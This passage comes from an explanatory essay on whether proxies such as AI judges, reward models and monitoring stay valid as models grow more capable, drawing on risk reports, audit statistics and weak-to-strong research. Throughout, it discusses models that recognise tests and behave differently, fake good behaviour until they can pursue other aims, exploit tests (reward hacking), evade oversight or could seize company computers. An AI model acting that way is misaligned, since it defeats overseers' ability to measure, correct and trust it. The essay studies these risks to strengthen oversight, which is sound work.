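These rates come from training and tests, but the formula at the start of this section depends on the difference between t and u. A model that suspects a test in every conversation would have a high recognition rate but behave the same way in tests and in real use. A developer would therefore also need to measure the rate in real use, using the same method.

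### Can safe tests vouch for dangerous conditions?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think no record of passed tests can solve this problem. They argue that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to do irreparable harm. The AI that matters most will be strong enough to do such harm, so it will act under conditions that no earlier test reproduced. If it fails, nobody will be able to correct the mistake and try again.

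This argument doesn't depend on deception, because an agent that gains the ability to change live servers has options that its predecessors' tests could not cover. Deception makes the problem worse, because an AI whose aims conflict with its developers' has a reason to behave well until it can successfully pursue those aims. Such behavior would be the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

The argument holds only if something that affects the AI's behaviour changes once failure becomes dangerous, and evidence gathered beforehand doesn't reveal it. The first condition is plausible for any AI that can tell how closely people are supervising it. The second is harder to defend as a general rule, because the honesty experiment was safe and still exposed a dependence on the grader that an ordinary honesty test would have missed. Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to deny that passing tests on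 weaker AIs can show that a much stronger one can be trusted, but this doesn't rule out that some experiment on weaker AIs could reveal how the stronger one would fail.

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, accepts that developers may have to get a sufficiently dangerous system right the first time, but says they can still learn from earlier failures. Weaker systems should show milder forms of the same problems, and if capability rises in small steps, researchers can study those problems before they become catastrophic.

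His reply holds only if the milder failures come first, are noticeable, and leave people enough time to respond. The coding experiment met these conditions within one training run, since the model could explain exploits about 40 steps before it used them frequently. The traffic simulation did not, because smaller networks gave no sign of the blocked on-ramp. Developers also have to use the warning to find the cause. If they only penalise the visible cheating, they may get a model like the coding model that stopped cheating under complete tests but kept the ability and soon used it again.

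Developers partly control the size of the steps, since they could train and study intermediate models. But they have less time to study each one as progress speeds up. METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also becoming more difficult to measure.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the problem in two. Developers first have to establish that a model isn't behaving well just to influence what they conclude about it. If they can, then how its good behaviour carries over to dangerous situations becomes an ordinary scientific question. Researchers can train models in one set of safe situations, test them in another, and learn what makes good behaviour carry over.

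Both parts are hard to satisfy. To rule out faking, developers need a method that the model can't detect. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting the beliefs they had implanted, but a more capable model might find it odd that its grader cares so much about quotation marks. The method has been validated only on systems weaker than those where it would matter most. Carlsmith's second part requires that lessons from moving between safe situations also hold for the move to a dangerous one. This is easier to believe if the dangerous situation differs only in ways that researchers can imitate.

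Much of the dispute therefore depends on which situations researchers can imitate safely. They can make a model believe that its grader rewards dishonesty, and perhaps that there is no grader. They can also give it false opportunities to do harm and see whether it takes them. But they can't safely give it a real opportunity to take control of a company's computers, and a model able to take control may also be able to tell a real opportunity from a false one. Experiments can provide evidence about how a model would behave in the situations researchers can imitate, as long as the deception works. For real opportunities to take control, developers have to rely on an argument about why the model would still behave well, or on the claim that it is not yet capable of doing much harm.

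### A risk judged low because capabilities were limited

A recent assessment of Anthropic's models relied mainly on such a claim about capability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. The newer assessment covered models up to July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model.

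Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier, weaker models suggests that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in the newer, stronger ones. It also claims that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. The first claim depends on the second, because detecting no misbehaviour is reassuring only if the company would probably have detected any that occurred.

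A clean monitoring record is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is better at avoiding detection. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misbehave covertly. If monitoring would catch such a model 90 percent of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 1 percent. If monitoring would catch a more capable model only 20 percent of the time, a clean record lowers the chance only to about 8 percent. Anthropic acknowledges, among other limitations, that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks.

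METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

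The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed during its review of their work.

Limited capability is a good reason to think that a particular model is safe. A model that can't carry out a long plan without being noticed is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that requires one, whatever its aims. But this reason doesn't carry over to the next model the way evidence of good aims might. It applies only while capabilities stay below some level, so developers have to know that level and how close the model is to it.

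They are finding the second harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities without harder tasks. Other evidence suggested that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend and probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

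## Testing the proxy again on the stronger system

Once a stronger model exists, its developer no longer has to predict how the proxy will behave on it. If someone can still grade the model's work, the developer can measure the true outcome on a random sample of its outputs and compare it with the proxy's predictions. The developer can use this *audit* to decide whether to release the model or keep training it on the same reward, though not whether to train it in the first place.

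### The mean-residual test

Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, works as follows:

1. Score outputs from a base policy with a cheap judge, and obtain true labels for a small share of them.
2. Fit a curve f that converts a judge score S into an expected outcome. The curve can also use other information X, such as the length of the reply.
3. Generate and score fresh outputs from the new policy, and average f(S, X) over them.
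4. Label a random sample of those outputs, calculate the *residual* Y − f(S, X) for each, and test whether the mean residual is zero.

The mean residual is the gap G(π₁) from the first section, with the score converted to the scale of the true outcome. It equals the error in the estimate from step 3, so a mean of zero is what a developer needs to trust the level. If the test fails, Landesberg and Narayan advise fitting a new curve for that policy or refusing to report a level for it.

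They tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. The base policy was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, at about 16 times the price, supplied the labels they treated as ground truth. The table gives the results for the other four policies, along with a measure of coverage.

| New policy | Coverage by the base policy | Mean-residual test |
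|---|---|---|
| Same model, different random seed | 79.6 percent | Passed |
| Same model, different instructions | 49.4 percent | Passed |
| Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters | 19.0 percent | Passed |
| Built to give poor, confusing answers | 25.6 percent | Failed, with a mean of −0.31 |

To calculate coverage, they dropped the tenth of the new policy's outputs to which that policy gave the lowest average probability per token. Coverage is the share of the base policy's outputs whose average probability under the new policy is at least as high as the lowest among the remaining outputs. They advise against estimating the new policy's quality by reweighting old outputs when coverage is below about 70 percent. Their reweighting methods ranked pairs of policies correctly at most 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while the best method using fresh outputs was correct 94 percent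 of the time.

Coverage did not predict which policy would fail. The largest model had the lowest coverage and passed, while the unhelpful policy had slightly more and failed. When coverage is low, the developer can't tell from the old outputs whether the proxy still works for the new policy, and so needs labels on new outputs. A simpler warning sign is that a new policy's scores often fall outside the range used to fit the curve, because the curve is flat there. Landesberg and Narayan flag a policy when more than 5 percent of its scores fall outside that range.

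The most encouraging result is the pass for the largest model, which has almost six times as many parameters as the base. But the two models come from the same family, the prompts were ordinary chat, and nobody had trained either model to score well with this judge. The test therefore covered an increase in capability without any extra optimisation pressure. A judge can also fail without such pressure, as when GPT-4o mini overrated its own programs in a separate experiment, with a mean residual of −0.065.

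As an earlier example showed, a calibration curve can fail when the new model is right much more often, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Landesberg and Narayan measured this kind of mismatch in another experiment, where about 51 percent of the test cases were positive. A curve fitted to data with 30 percent positive cases gave an estimate 0.14 too low, and one fitted to data with 70 percent gave an estimate 0.14 too high. Correcting for the judge's error rates instead kept the error below 0.007. But when the fitting data and the test cases had the same share of positives, the curve was more precise, with a typical error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for the correction.

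### What a zero mean can hide

Errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the curve underrates a support agent's password replies by 0.05 and overrates its invoice replies by 0.05. If the audit sample contains equal numbers of both, the mean residual is zero. If the company then gives the agent 80 percent invoices, the curve overrates its work by 0.03 on average. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also testing the residuals within each tenth of the score range and within subgroups. The top tenth is especially important when the developer will use the score for best-of-n or training, since both select from there.

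Rare disasters hardly change the mean residual. If one reply in a thousand loses a point and the proxy doesn't detect it, the mean shifts by only 0.001.

The test also depends on the labels. If GPT-5 and the cheaper judge both overrate confident answers, the residuals will not show it. Correcting the judge for a suspected bias can also make it less accurate. Landesberg and Narayan improved their rankings by including length in the curve, but *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that correcting for length helps only when length is unrelated to true quality. In one set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with human ratings at 0.79, and the correction made the best summaries harder to find. In a set of chatbot answers, it lowered the share of the two best answers recovered from 58 to 52 percent. One model's long replies may be padded while its successor's are thorough,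 so a correction that worked for the first model needs testing again on the second.

### How many labels an audit needs

For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the number of labels that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of d is about

n = (2.8 × σ / d)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the residuals. With σ = 0.3 and d = 0.05, n is about 280. The table compares this with some other requirements, using the same σ for the first three rows.

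| What the developer wants to establish | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the mean has shifted by 0.05 | 280 |
| The same for four policies, with a stricter threshold to limit false alarms | 400 for each policy |
| Whether the mean has shifted by 0.01 | 7,100 |
| That fewer than 1 output in 1,000 is a failure, if the audit finds none | 3,000 |
| The same, if the audit finds one | 4,700 |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. With σ = 0.3, an audit can reliably detect only shifts of about 0.12 or more using 50 labels, and about 0.06 or more using 200. Either number would have been enough to detect the unhelpful policy, but 50 would probably have been too few to detect GPT-4o mini's leniency towards itself.

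A small audit is also easy to pass, as Prentice's test was for surrogates in small trials. A developer who wants evidence that the shift is small should require its whole confidence interval to lie within the tolerated range. If the true shift is zero, about 310 labels give an 80 percent chance of showing that it lies between −0.05 and +0.05, using the 90 percent interval that is usual for such tests.

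The figure for rare failures is 3,000 because a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing that many cases in a row. A clean audit of that size therefore rules out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. This standard is demanding because even a system with a failure rate of 1 in 3,000 would fail at least once in 63 percent of such audits.

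At Landesberg and Narayan's prices, 280 GPT-5 labels for each of the four new policies would cost about $2.50. If an expert grades the outputs instead, at ten minutes each, 280 labels take 47 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours. Auditing the average is therefore affordable for many products, but showing that serious failures are rare is expensive, and the developer has to pay again for every new model.

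### How relying on a proxy removes the evidence against it

A company that trusts its proxy has less reason to measure the true outcome. Under the release rule described earlier, it runs live experiments only on changes whose scores leave room for doubt, so it never learns how the changes it released on the score alone affected customers. Schultzberg proves that the data from the experiments it does run are consistent with any share of those untested releases being harmful, from none to all.

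The changes that skip the experiment have the largest gains in score, so reward hacking would do the most damage there. Schultzberg proposes running the experiment anyway on a random sample of these changes. The company can release each sampled change to most customers while a small random group keeps the old version, so the audit doesn't delay the release. The sample of changes has to be random because auditing only the suspicious ones would miss the most convincing failures.

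Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period and releases about 19 of them based on the score alone. From the seventh period on, gains in true judged quality beyond 2 points reduced the benefit to customers. The share of releases that did no good or did harm rose to 31 percent, above the promised limit of 10 percent. Monitoring the ordinary experiments detected this shift in only 1.7 percent of simulated runs. When the company audited 40 percent of its releases, it detected the shift in 96 percent of runs, typically three and a half periods after the shift began. Over the rest of the simulation, audits cut the number of harmful releases from 59 to 23.

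Those three and a half periods contain about 27 audited releases. A team that revises prompts every day could collect that many quickly, but a developer that releases two flagship models a year would need more than a decade. For large upgrades, the developer has to audit random outputs within each release instead, for example by grading a few hundred every month. The outputs should come from real use, because a capable policy may recognise a test and behave differently in it.

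### Accelerated approval and its delays

Drug regulators have long approved some drugs based on a surrogate and checked the true outcome later. In 1992 the FDA began granting *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases based on surrogates that were only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

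Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed 166 such approvals for cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still open. The median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal, so patients typically spent longer with the approvals that failed. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, which had nearly identical counts, found that 23 percent of the settled cases had ended in withdrawal.

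Conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Part of this difference may be due to manufacturers starting trials earlier for drugs they believed in. Drugs that lengthened survival also converted faster, in 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the others, and Tibau and colleagues suggest treating a long delay as a warning about the drug. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require confirmatory trials to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards.

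Confirmatory trials have also not always measured the true outcome. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, cite evidence that for more than half of accelerated approvals, the confirmatory trial used a surrogate again. An AI developer would make the same mistake by auditing one AI judge with another that has the same biases.

Early access still helped many people. Naci and colleagues estimate that about 179,000 patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and 2020. About 45 percent of them received a drug for a use where it lengthened survival, and 17 percent received one for a use that was later withdrawn. The drugs added an estimated 76,000 years of life, but three approvals accounted for 68 percent of that gain. Waiting for confirmation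 would have avoided the failures but lost much of this benefit.

The most useful lesson for AI is to start the audit before the release. A developer could prepare the sampling plan, hire the graders and set the threshold for withdrawal while the model is still in training. How quickly the outcome appears also matters. *Expediting treatments in the 21st century* reports that HIV drugs left accelerated approval sooner than cancer drugs, and lists the speed at which clinical outcomes develop among the factors that should affect the timing. A developer can check a support agent's replies after seven days, but if the true outcome is whether code stays secure for three years, the developer will probably have replaced the model before the audit is complete.

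### When the judge is no better than the system it judges

All these audits assume that someone can supply true labels. In the experiment with Llama models, GPT-5 was more capable than any of the policies it graded. A developer with the world's strongest model has no stronger model to grade it, and human experts may be slow or may disagree.

One response is to label a few outputs and let an AI judge score a great many more. The developer measures the judge's average error on the labelled outputs and subtracts it from the judge's overall average. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much labelling this can save. With unlimited judge scores, the best such method is worth

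1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many true labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this factor can't exceed two. The audit that needed 280 labels would still need at least 140.

Suppose a model and a judge each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. If the judge marks the model's answer right whenever the two agree, the correlation between its marks and the truth is about 0.62, and the factor is 1.6. If the judge were right 99 percent of the time, the factor would be almost 10. Such a judge is therefore most useful for checking models weaker than itself. In experiments on two benchmarks, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when top models judged much weaker ones.

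Without any true labels, a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks an answer correct when it matches its own, so each model loses a point for every question that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. A therefore scores 95 and B scores 85, although B is more accurate. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever a judge grades yes-or-no answers from models that get everything right that the judge does, and more.

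A judge that is right about most outputs can still rank models wrongly. If it is right about 85 percent of each model's outputs, its estimate of a model's average score could still be off by up to 15 points in either direction. The ranking of two models is then guaranteed to be correct only if they differ by more than 30 points, and leading models usually differ by a few points.

These limits are less severe where checking an answer is easier than producing one. A simple program can verify a formal proof that it could never have found, and in such cases the judge's verdicts are more accurate than the model's answers. The limits apply in full to work such as strategic advice, where a judge that could reliably recognise the best answer could probably have written it.

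### Learning from weaker supervisors

A stronger judge might nonetheless learn from weaker ones. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this in 2023, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes in three steps. Researchers train a small model on true labels, then train a large model on the small one's labels, and finally train another copy of the large model on true labels to see what it could have achieved. The *performance gap recovered* is

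(large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with true labels − small model).

If the small model is 70 percent accurate, and the large model is 74 percent accurate when trained on weak labels and 80 percent when trained on true labels, the large model has recovered 40 percent of the gap. It can do better than the small model because it already has much of the ability the task requires and may not reproduce the small model's random mistakes. It is more likely to learn mistakes that the small model makes consistently. For reward models, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap.

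Later results are mixed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) trained large models on a smaller model's attempts at interactive tasks. The large models consistently beat the small one, and the paper reports that they recovered up to 39.4 percent of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models. The paper also proves that, under its assumptions, training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer, because the labels are biased and adding more of them doesn't remove the bias.

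Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models trained this way still work on new data. Their teachers had 1 and 1.7 billion parameters and their students 8 billion. They trained each student on one set of preference data about helpfulness or harmlessness, then tested it on other sets with different prompts, response styles and sources of labels. In one case, a student beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on the original data but by only 0.5 on another set. In another, the student recovered 1,537 percent of the gap between its teacher and a large model trained on true labels on the original data, yet did 0.4 points worse than its teacher on a different set. The percentage was that large only because the gap was very small, so the developer should look at accuracy as well as the ratio.

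Le and colleagues got better results by penalising the student for moving its internal representations far from where they were before training. With one training dataset, this raised the student's advantage over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but in one of the remaining cases the student was still 2.6 points worse than its teacher on new data. The researchers could detect these failures only because every dataset came with labels they could treat as correct.

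A related hope is *easy-to-hard generalisation*, in which people label easy tasks and the reward model learns to judge hard ones. In 2024, Sun and colleagues trained reward models on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark and used them to judge answers to the harder problems. By choosing among 1,024 attempts at each problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5 percent of a test set of easy and hard problems, although people had supervised only the easy levels. Mathematics suits this approach because valid steps follow the same rules at every level of difficulty. The approach is less suited to the programming tasks in SpecBench, where passing tests of single features did not guarantee that the features worked together.

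A reward model can also be useful if it is smaller than the best available one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained policies with reward models of 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters from one family. On Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, policies trained with the two smaller models scored 80.3 and 81.3, matching the result with the largest. However, all three reward models learned from the same preference data, and an AI judge also scores Arena-Hard, so this is weak evidence that a small reward model could supervise work that people can't grade.

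### Revalidating in steps

If a large jump in capability defeats the graders, developers can try to divide it into smaller ones:

1. Start with a system whose work people can grade reliably.
2. Train a somewhat stronger system.
3. Grade a random sample of its outputs. The earlier system can help by pointing out possible errors for people to check.
4. Refit the calibration curve, or retrain the judge, and use the result to train or select the next system.
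5. Repeat the audit on that system before relying on the proxy again.

A developer who retrains the judge has to check it on outputs from both the new system and older ones. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between *future-proofing* a judge and keeping it *backward-compatible*. If the retrained judge handles the latest outputs well but scores older ones differently than the previous judge did, the developer can no longer compare the new system with its predecessors.

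Nobody has established how much a system's parameters or computing power can increase before the proxy needs testing again. A calibration curve held across a sixfold increase between two Llama models, but Pan and colleagues' traffic networks changed strategy abruptly at a certain size. Smaller steps don't always solve the problem, since Burns and colleagues found that passing labels up through models of intermediate size helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models.

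Setting the step size by what the audit can establish is more useful. Suppose a new model's converted score is 0.06 higher than the old model's, whose true average the developer knows well. An audit with 280 labels measures the mean residual to within about 0.035. If the residual is −0.01, the true gain is 0.05, give or take 0.035, and the developer can be fairly confident of an improvement. If the residual is −0.05, the true gain is 0.01 and could easily be a loss. The second result is a reason to collect more labels or go back to an intermediate version of the model. Developers can save intermediate versions throughout training and audit several, which also makes an abrupt change easier to locate.

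Mistakes can accumulate over many steps if each system grades its successor. This doesn't happen when people supply true labels each time, because earlier mistakes then don't affect later audits. Suppose each new grader overrates outputs by 0.02 more than the grader before it. An audit that compares the two graders on 280 outputs has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the shift. After ten steps, the last grader is wrong by 0.2. Comparing it with human labels on 280 outputs would almost certainly reveal that error, so developers should keep some tasks that people can still grade and use them to check the grader at every step.

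Researchers can also rehearse the whole procedure on tasks where experts know the answers. One team works without those answers, starting with weak graders and moving up to stronger ones, and another team checks the final grades against the answers. A failure would show that the procedure is unsafe even on familiar work. A success would be evidence about steps of similar size on similar tasks, but the next real step might require a skill that the rehearsal did not include.

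A proxy can be retested on a stronger system only while there is an independent source of truth to test it against. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe five levels of training, from people judging every output to a system in which the policy, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. They warn that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors and exploitation as it relies less on independent evidence. At the last level, the policy and its evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stagnates or declines, and more audits by the same evaluators would not detect this.

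Developers may have to stop earlier, for example because outcomes take years to appear or there are too few experts to grade enough outputs. For some harms, such as an agent taking control of a company's computers, they can't safely collect a sample at any step.
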